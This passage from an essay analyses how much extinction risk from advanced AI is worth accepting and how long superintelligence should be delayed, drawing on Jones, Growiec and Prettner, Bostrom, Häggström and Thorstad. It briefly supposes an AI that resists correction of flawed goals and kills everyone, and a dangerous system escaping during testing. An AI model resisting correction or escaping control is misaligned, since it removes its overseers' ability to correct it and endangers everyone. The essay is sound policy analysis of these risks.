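| η | AI raises growth to 10% | Singularity | Singularity, less discounting |
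|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

In the last column, Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. The cutoff at η = 2 falls by more than half, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. With no discounting, the head start is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units, or about seven years of life at the ceiling. A society that expected to last 10,000 years with a constant population would accept an extinction risk of at most 7/10,000, or 0.07%, for that head start. If it expected to last a million years, it would accept at most seven in a million.

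This low tolerance for risk depends on growth continuing without AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could slow that growth. If growth without AI stopped completely, welfare would stay at 6 forever. The cutoff would then be 1/7, or about 14%, at every discount rate, because the singularity would multiply welfare by the same factor at every date. So the far future counts heavily against the gamble only if we would eventually become rich without taking it.

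### Longer lives or more people?

AI might also cure diseases. In a further set of calculations, Jones supposes that it halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs become much higher:

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | Singularity | Singularity, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 57.2% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
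| 3 | 26.5% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

The ceiling on utility limits how good a year of life can be, but not how many years people live. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a singularity with η = 2 is worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350. Even if AI didn't raise consumption, people already close to the ceiling would accept a 25% risk of extinction to get the lower death rate.

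Here, caring more about the future has the opposite effect. In the last column, the effective rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The future is worth about 1,230 if people forgo the singularity and 14,000 if it succeeds, so they should accept a risk of up to 91%.

Most of this gain comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population is larger in every later year and the difference keeps growing. If ρ is zero, his figures for less discounting imply a birth rate of 0.45%. Without AI, the population shrinks by 0.55% a year, and only 0.4% of it is left after 1,000 years. With AI, it shrinks by 0.05% a year, and 61% is left. The choice is therefore between a population that dwindles away and one that almost sustains itself, and a society could achieve the same slower decline without AI if people had more children.

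Jones recognises that the constant birth rate may look suspicious, so he also tries a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the value of the future, and the cutoff is 50%. But doubling lifespans also doubles the population, so this case does not separate the value of longer lives from the value of more people. If births fell just enough to keep the population at its level without AI, the lower death rate would add nothing to Jones's total, which counts years of life regardless of who lives them. At η = 2, the cutoff would then go back to 7.1%, or to 3.1% with less discounting.

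Living twice as long is clearly worth something to people alive today. If we count only their welfare and don't discount it, then with η = 2, a singularity that leaves the death rate at 1% is worth an extinction risk of up to 4.8%, and one that halves the death rate is worth a risk of up to 52%. On this person-affecting view, which ignores everyone whose existence depends on the choice, longer lives are valuable in themselves. On an impersonal view, which also counts future people, the cutoff is high only if AI increases the total number of years that people live.

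### Nearly no risk at all?

Growiec and Prettner reach much lower cutoffs for some values of η. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. If the AI's goals fit human flourishing, consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year, but if they don't, everyone dies. Without the takeover, growth is 1.75%. The following table shows the highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction when ρ is 3% and successful AI raises growth to 30%.

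| η | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

(Their text gives the cutoff at η = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the figure in their table is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The last column changes only the value of life, replacing Growiec and Prettner's with Jones's. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone who consumes only the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At η = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for the average American. At η = 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million. These values are implausibly high, because people regularly accept small risks of death, such as crossing a road, to save money.

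So the near-zero cutoffs depend more on the choice of zero point than on AI. With Jones's value of life, a planner with η = 2 would still reject a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction but accept one with a 5% chance.

They also tried η = 0.7, for which utility is unbounded. If consumption grows by 30% a year, welfare eventually grows by 9% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, a successful future has infinite value, so the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. This result depends on the assumption that growth of 30% can continue forever.

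Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction, which matches their results for η = 1 but not for η = 2. When η is 1 and growth is 30%, lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% raises the highest risk people would accept from 34% to 88%, because the welfare gap between the two futures keeps widening. When η is 2, the same change lowers it from 0.0013% to 0.0002%, because the slower economy catches up in welfare.

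They also consider extinction that is certain but comes later. At ρ = 3% and 30% growth, the planner would accept extinction if it were at least 42 years away with η = 1, 196 years away with η = 1.5, or 379 years away with η = 2. At 3%, the discount factor after 196 years is 0.0028, so losing everything after that date counts about as much as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. This is why the planner with η = 1.5 would accept either. At ρ = 0.2%, that planner would require more than 3,500 years. They add that with no discounting, an endless human future is always better than one that ends.

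An AI might also start with good goals but resist correction when they turn out to be flawed. If this kills everyone after 50 years, the planner with η = 1.5 and ρ = 3% would tolerate a 1.2% chance of it, over four times the cutoff for immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner also model a yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a maximum. The planner would accept a maximum of up to 0.009% a year, or about 0.9% a century. With η = 1, the planner would accept up to 1.7% a year.

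### Is the best possible life only a sixth better than ours?

Jones's low cutoffs depend on a low ceiling, and the evidence for that ceiling is weak. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of η that are mostly above 1, but these are based on how people save and take risks at ordinary levels of wealth. Someone who would turn down an even chance of doubling or halving their income values extra money less as they get richer, but we can infer very little from that about what they could do with a million times as much, or whether η would stay the same.

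More importantly, a singularity might improve life in ways that today's consumption cannot. For instance, an AI might find a cure for severe depression, which no amount of money can buy now. Suppose that such discoveries raised the ceiling at η = 2 by half, from 7 to 10.5, and that people could never make them without AI. A singularity that raised it at once would be worth 10.5/0.02 = 525, compared with 325 for forgoing it, so the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 38%.

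Reducing the discount rate would then lower the cutoff only to 33%, rather than to zero, because the difference between 7 and 10.5 would last as long as humanity did. But if people would have made the same discoveries a century or two later anyway, the singularity would again be only a head start, and someone who cared about the far future would accept very little risk to get it.

People who share a discount rate can still disagree widely about the value of a singularity if one thinks AI would give us sooner what we would get anyway and another thinks it would give us something otherwise out of reach. Jones's models are about the first case, and Ord's examples of life becoming twice or ten times as good are about the second.

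### What if extinction is not worth zero?

Everyone's death need not be the end of everything valuable. If the AIs that replaced us had good lives, some people would regard the loss as smaller, and if they suffered terribly, the outcome could be worse than an empty world. In Jones's case with η = 2 and unchanged mortality, success is worth 350 and forgoing the AI is worth 325. If the outcome after human extinction is worth a fraction x of 325, the risk cutoff is

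(350 − 325)/(350 − 325x)

When x is zero, this gives a cutoff of 7.1%. The cutoff would be 13% if the AI civilisation were worth half as much as the human one, and 43% if it were worth nine tenths as much. If the two were worth the same, any risk would be acceptable. If the AI civilisation were as bad as the human future would have been good, x would be −1 and the cutoff would fall to 3.7%.

Digital minds could also make success more valuable. Jones's population includes only humans, but computers might one day run minds that have experiences and whose welfare matters. If the singularity created nine digital minds for every human, all as well off as the humans, total welfare would be ten times as large and the cutoff would be 91%. With 999 for every human, the cutoff would be 99.9%. Counting average welfare instead would remove this effect, since adding minds that are as well off as everyone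 else doesn't change the average.

As with longer lives, the extreme cutoffs come from large numbers. Someone who adds up welfare and expects trillions of happy digital minds should accept almost any risk if the only alternative is that those minds never exist. This conclusion is only as strong as the beliefs that such minds would have experiences and be happy, and that there is no safer way to create them.

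### Is extinction just many deaths?

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which could justify lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

The equivalence depends on his constant birth rate. If a plague kills a tenth of the population and nothing else changes, every later generation is a tenth smaller, so the loss is a tenth of the whole future. But if the survivors had more children and the population grew by an extra 1% a year, it would recover in about 11 years, and the lost welfare would add up to roughly half a year of everyone's. Extinction leaves no survivors to have more children, so for a humanity that would otherwise last 1,000 years, the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is 100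 years of everyone's welfare.

Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept the same risk of extinction, because their children can outlive them. They cite work in evolutionary theory finding that natural selection favours more caution about risks that strike everyone together than about equal risks that strike individuals separately. Estimates of the value of life come from risks that strike individuals, so Jones's figure of six years of consumption may be too low when everyone could die at once.

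Growiec and Prettner suggest that if society is especially averse to extinction, this adds to ρ, and they try a range of values for ρ. That doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their results for η = 2 and 30% growth, raising ρ from 0.2% to 5% makes the tolerable risk about six times as high, when greater aversion to extinction should lower it. It would be better to give extinction a value below zero, so that it counts as worse than the loss of everyone's welfare. If the additional loss were as large as the value of the future itself, Jones's cutoff would fall from 7.1% to 3.7%, the same as if unhappy AIs replaced us.

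## How long should superintelligence be delayed?

A risk cutoff compares adopting an AI now with never adopting it, but we could also adopt it later, when it might be safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written twice about how long to wait, counting different people each time. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people alive today and found that they would often do best to launch a superintelligence within a few years, even at a considerable risk of extinction. He does not define superintelligence precisely, but he has in mind an AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

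Bostrom did not change his mind in the 2026 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on his 2014 book, already lists the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive now may die before advanced technology can save them. He also does not present the 2026 paper as his overall verdict. He had planned to add an impersonal analysis but set it aside, and he writes that his results do not, on their own, support any particular policy.

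### Ten million years for one percentage point

"Astronomical Waste" starts by estimating the loss from delay. Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses about 30 trillion potential lives. That seems to make speed extremely urgent.

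Galaxies last for billions of years. A civilisation that could have lasted a billion years and starts one year late loses only a billionth of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that value, so on this view we should accept a delay of up to ten million years to achieve it. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

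This result depends almost entirely on not discounting. With a pure time preference of ρ, a delay of d years multiplies the value of everything after the launch by e^(−ρd). Suppose that waiting would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. The chance of success then rises from 90% to 91%, which is an increase of 1.1%, so the longest acceptable delay is about 0.011/ρ years. That is 11 years at a rate of 0.1%, 13 months at 1% and four months at 3%. (Counting the good years before the launch would allow somewhat longer delays.)

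### What do we gain by arriving sooner?

The loss Bostrom attributes to delay depends on an assumption about how humanity ends, as Ord has shown in work on the value of advancing progress. Suppose we bring all future progress forward by a year, so that people in every year live as well as they would otherwise have lived a year later. If humanity ends on the same date either way, we replace a year at today's standard of living with a year at the standard people will have reached by the end. This is a lasting benefit if life gets better over time, even without discounting.

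But faster progress may also bring humanity's end forward. For example, if some future technology is going to destroy us, we may invent it a year sooner. We then lose a year like this one without gaining one at the end, so faster progress makes the total value slightly lower.

"Astronomical Waste" is about the case where the end date is fixed, because the stars will burn out at the same time whatever we do. A year's delay then loses a year of civilisation at its greatest extent. If humanity instead lasts a fixed time after building a superintelligence, a year's delay loses nothing and adds a year of life as it is now. Ord concludes that we know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to say whether speeding everything up is good. He thinks changing which kinds of progress come first is more promising.

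Someone with a substantial discount rate ρ can ignore this problem, because the end of humanity is probably so far away that they give it almost no weight. For them, the main consideration is the benefit of having better lives sooner. Ord's argument therefore matters most to people who do not discount, who also lose the least, proportionally, by waiting.

### When should we stop waiting?

While we wait for a safer superintelligence, something else could kill us, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. D. Binder's simple 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, weighs that background risk against the risk of launching. Its rule is to launch once the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of background risk.

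To see how this works, let p be the chance that a launch today would end in extinction, and suppose that research lowers p at a rate r. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success, 1 − p, at a proportional rate of rp/(1 − p). Meanwhile, background risk lowers the chance that we survive to launch anything at the rate h. The two are equal when

p = h/(h + r)

We should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it is below.

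If h is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumed, and research lowers the launch risk by a tenth every year, the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. Any rate of pure time preference is added to h in this formula.

| ρ | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 23 years |
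| 0.5% | 5.4% | 12 years |
| 1% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 3% | 23% | None |

Nobody knows how fast research would reduce the risk, so these numbers are only illustrative. The rule also counts only success, which makes sense only if life after a successful launch is worth so much that we can ignore the years before it. Someone who doesn't discount and expects a vast future would naturally assume this. At a 3% discount rate, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth only 33 present years, so the last row applies only if success would make life far better than it is now.

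### Forty years or 1,400

The 2026 paper shifts its focus from the risk that humanity will die out to the risk that each of us will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could just as well say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

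The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, and most would eventually die from accidents and other causes unrelated to ageing. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

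(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

Discounting at a yearly rate of ρ = 3% lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. With a constant yearly death rate of m, a life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. The life people have now is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and the longer one is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The cutoff is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Bostrom does not report this figure or the other discounted cutoffs in the table below, which come from putting different values into his formulas.

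| ρ | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 85% | 97% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

The discount rate cancels out in Ord's general rule, but it matters here because the benefit comes late. After ten years, 78% of people would still be alive without superintelligence and 99% with it, but after a hundred years the gap widens to 8% and 93%. Someone who discounts at 3% gives the hundredth year a weight of only 0.05, so most of the gain disappears. But if life also becomes ten times as good, much of the benefit comes immediately and discounting makes little difference.

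Even 44% is far above the 7.1% that Jones found, with η = 2, for a singularity that only makes people richer.

### How long should people alive today wait?

Next, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, as in Binder's model, and asks which launch date gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. Waiting another year costs the lives of those who die during it, but it makes a successful launch more likely for everyone else. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it and r the rate at which research lowers the risk, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

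(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is almost the same as Binder's formula, but with individual deaths in place of human extinction. With risk falling by a tenth each year, the answer is 19%, compared with 0.9% for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. The columns of the following table show the risk of launching today, and the entries show how long people should wait if they do not discount.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
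|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table repeats the figure of 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently by mistake. His formula gives 31.4.)

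Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. In the 50% column, if the risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's wait reduces it from 50% to 49.5%, while 2.5% of the population dies. The deaths outweigh the reduction in risk, so people should launch at once. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worthwhile at first, but after 1.7 years hardly any risk is left. The longest waits come at rates in between, when research makes steady progress but takes a long time to remove most of the risk.

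The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because many people are young, and most of them will not die for several decades. With the lower rate in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. For a 50% risk, it is 20 years instead of nine. These longer waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but they suggest that many of the waits in the table are much too short.

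Bostrom emphasises that the best date also differs between people. In his model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch in about four months, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward.

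### When discounting lengthens the wait, and when it shortens it

If superintelligence would only make life longer, discounting is a reason to wait, because it gives the extra centuries less weight but leaves dying in a failed launch next year almost as bad as before. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes Bostrom's advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. By then, about one in four million of the people alive today would remain, even on the model's unrealistic assumption that their death rate never rises. In practice, then, the advice is never to launch.

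If superintelligence would also make life better, each year of delay is another year without that improvement. This matters more to people who discount the future, because delay moves the better years later, when they count for less. The table shows the best length of delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
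| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

The first row and the last column are Bostrom's figures, and the other two come from his formula. The formula also shows where the effect changes direction, which is when life after the launch is

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

times as good as now. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this is 1.23, so discounting shortens the wait as soon as superintelligence would make life at least 23% better. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, life would have to become 3.4 times as good. So learning that someone has a high discount rate does not tell us whether they should want superintelligence sooner or later.

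People benefit from a better life after a launch only if they survive it, so it can be worth waiting for the launch to become safer. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk of death that falls by a tenth each year, people should never launch immediately if the risk is above 34%, however much better life would be afterwards.

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more of them they have. He points out that few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately. He assumes a mild form of this preference, based on studies of how patients value length of life. This raises the 6.7-year delay in the table to 8.4 years, when the risk of extinction would still be 21%.

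### Build quickly, then pause?

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate, but research may go much faster once the system exists, because researchers could test it instead of guessing what it will be like and could use it to help with their work. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would remove almost half of the risk, and the following five years would remove less than a quarter of what was left.

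Under these assumptions, with a 3% discount rate and life after the launch twice as good, people should usually pause for a short time. If the system already existed and the risk were 5%, the best pause would be about four months. At 20% or 50% it would be 1.3 years, and at 80% it would be 6.3 years. These lengths recur because Bostrom assumes that research slows down at those points. The results support a general rule of pausing while research is reducing the risk quickly and launching when it no longer is, but the lengths themselves are not forecasts.

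In some cases, Bostrom finds that people should hurry to build the system so that this faster research can begin. If the system would normally take 20 years to build and the current risk is 50%, the best choice in his model is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

That advice assumes that a finished system is harmless until someone decides to launch it, but a dangerous system could escape during testing, or a spy could steal it and launch it immediately. Bostrom accounts for some of this danger by doubling the ordinary death rate once the system exists, which shortens the best pause for a 20% risk from 1.3 years to about seven months. But he treats the danger as extra deaths from bioweapons or war, not as a chance that the system itself ends humanity before the tests are finished. If that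 chance were large, it would have to be weighed against the faster research, and building the system more slowly might be safer.

A pause is also more useful if people act on what they learn during it. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. People launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In one scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points, because people stop waiting once the system has passed its tests. By the model's standard, both outcomes are better than fixing the launch date in advance.

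Medical progress could justify a much longer delay. If doctors could already keep death rates as low as Bostrom expects them to be with superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting. With a discount rate of 1.5% and a 50% risk, the best pause would then be 15 years. Some readers complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Younger people today have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence if effective treatments for ageing are likely within the next few decades without it.

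### Does the patient want the operation?

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI, holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis about existing people first. If someone builds a dangerous superintelligence in the next few years, the other half may be published too late.

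Häggström also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He cares about future generations, for example, and the model ignores that preference. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does not discuss consent either. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

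Readers raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner who never consults the patient. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need the impersonal analysis he had set aside. On the surgery comparison, he said that working out the trade-offs can help someone decide but does not settle who should decide. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks of it as one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a "moral parliament".

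Another reader said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. This is a serious problem for basing a decision on the model alone. At the 97% cutoff, any generation offered a one-in-twenty chance of living for 1,400 years should have accepted, even if failure meant extinction. If ten generations in a row had taken a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving them all.

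Bostrom answered that governments also give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that it is useful to work out what a theory implies even if we don't fully accept it. He had done the same for the impersonal view in 2003. His critic pointed out that governments do plan for later generations when they store nuclear waste, and that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

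Bostrom's model, like Jones's, does not distinguish between a chance that everyone dies and the certain death of the same share of people, according to a footnote in his paper. A reader objected that the model would therefore approve of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying, the reader said, and a 97% chance of extinction is even worse. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would be higher below that level. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

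Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay in the model much longer. Suppose, as one reader suggested, that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy allows a wait of almost 20 years, by which time the risk is 6%. The wait can be this much longer because launching a few years after the selfish best date changes life expectancy little, while the risk keeps falling.

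### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for an "extra year or two". Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised him for insisting in another essay that pushing ahead was the only option.

An extra year or two is close to the pauses that Bostrom's model recommends once the system exists. A pause at that point would reduce the risk more than an earlier one. On his assumptions, the first two years after the system is finished would halve the risk, while two years of research before that, at 5% a year, would reduce it by only a tenth. At today's death rate, about 125 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would die in two years. If superintelligence could have saved them all, a two-year pause after the system is finished would still benefit people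 alive today on balance unless the risk was already very low, but an earlier one would do so only if the risk was fairly high.

On the impersonal view, a two-year delay is very short. Under Binder's rule, the wait for a 20% risk was 29 years without pure time preference (ρ). Even if research lowered the launch risk by 90% a year instead of 10%, the wait would be 2.7 years. For two years to be optimal in the 10% case, ρ would have to be about 1.9%, higher than the rate Nordhaus used. Someone who gives future people full weight might still settle for a year or two because a longer delay is unachievable, but not because the losses from a longer wait would be too great.

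The leading company could pause until a competitor catches up, which Bostrom considers relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, so a pause of a year or two would require companies or governments to cooperate. Amodei proposed both coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

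Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to accept another one when it would do more good.

He thinks the main danger of a strict international ban is that it might never end. Young and healthy decision-makers might always prefer to wait a little longer, and by the time they are old, others will have taken their place. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but might turn into a permanent ban. If life without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with life with it, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent ban is below 11%. If it is worth half as much, the chance only has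 to be below 25%.

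## Does the risk of extinction shrink the value of the far future?

Bostrom's impersonal argument for waiting as long as ten million years to gain one percentage point of safety assumes that a civilisation that survives the launch could last billions of years. If some other catastrophe would probably end it within a few centuries, waiting would gain us far less.

### An expected future of a thousand years

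If the chance of extinction is always h a year, humanity lasts for another 1/h years on average. The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% gives 1,000 years, so if welfare stays at today's level, the whole future is worth only 1,000 times as much as this year, even without pure time preference.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that critics of longtermism don't have to defend pure time preference if a high risk of extinction shrinks the value of the far future anyway.

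But they have to defend the risk estimate. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have been farming. That is intuitively much too low, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern overstated the risk at least tenfold. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and its expected future is 5,500 years. As with Weitzman's declining rates, the lower figure largely determines the average over long periods.

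Not every catastrophe justifies discounting. A nuclear war that killed most people would probably leave survivors, whose descendants might live on for a very long time. What we do now could still make their lives better or worse. Estimates of existential risk overstate the chance of extinction because they also include permanent losses of humanity's potential that leave people alive.

### What is one safe century worth?

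Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, every century brings the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. Let V be the value of the future, measured in centuries. If we survive this century, we get its value and then face the same prospects again, so

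V = (1 − r)(1 + V), which gives V = (1 − r)/r.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk of extinction were that high in every century, the future would have an expected value of five centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that only to six, because we would be sure of this century and could expect five more after it.

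Removing this century's risk is worth one century, whatever r is. A higher risk gives us more to remove but leaves a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. But a reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 points is worth half a year if the risk is 20% a century, and 50 years if it is 0.2%.

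Lasting improvements change this less than one might expect. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century is worth a little over half a century, and lowering it to 2% is worth 45 centuries.

Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are more valuable than this one. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
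|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N times as much | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| N² times | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| N³ times | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes safety more valuable, but it also makes that value fall more sharply as the assumed risk rises. In the bottom row, which resembles Tarsney's expansion into space, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the value by more than a million. Thorstad doubts the growth assumed in that row, because demographers expect the population to shrink and a spacefaring civilisation would have to start expanding soon, in every direction at once.

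### The time of perils

The risk may not stay the same. According to the time of perils hypothesis, it is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves, with only some learning to control that power and survive. Thorstad thinks that people who believe extinction risk is high must accept this hypothesis to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

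Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six this century and 0.01% in every century after that. If we survive this century, we can expect about 10,000 centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it from five sixths to one, so it is worth a sixth of 10,000, or about 1,667 centuries. If the risk stayed at one in six in every century, removing this century's risk would be worth only one century.

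If the danger lasts for N centuries, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

centuries, where S is the value of the future once we are safe. The part before the plus sign is the gain while the danger lasts, which never exceeds one century. The rest comes from a better chance of reaching safety. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because we still have to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. Thorstad gives these results, in centuries, for removing a tenth of a 20% risk:

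| Risk per century once safe | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of this year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

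Pessimism about later centuries reduces the value of lowering extinction risk now, but pessimism about this century does not. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of the value of whatever follows, however high the risk is now. If the danger will end with this century, eliminating it is worth more the higher the risk is today.

But the risk has to fall a very long way. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 a century, or 0.01%. A total risk that low would mean that people had eliminated nearly every danger they create themselves.

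### Could a singularity end the danger?

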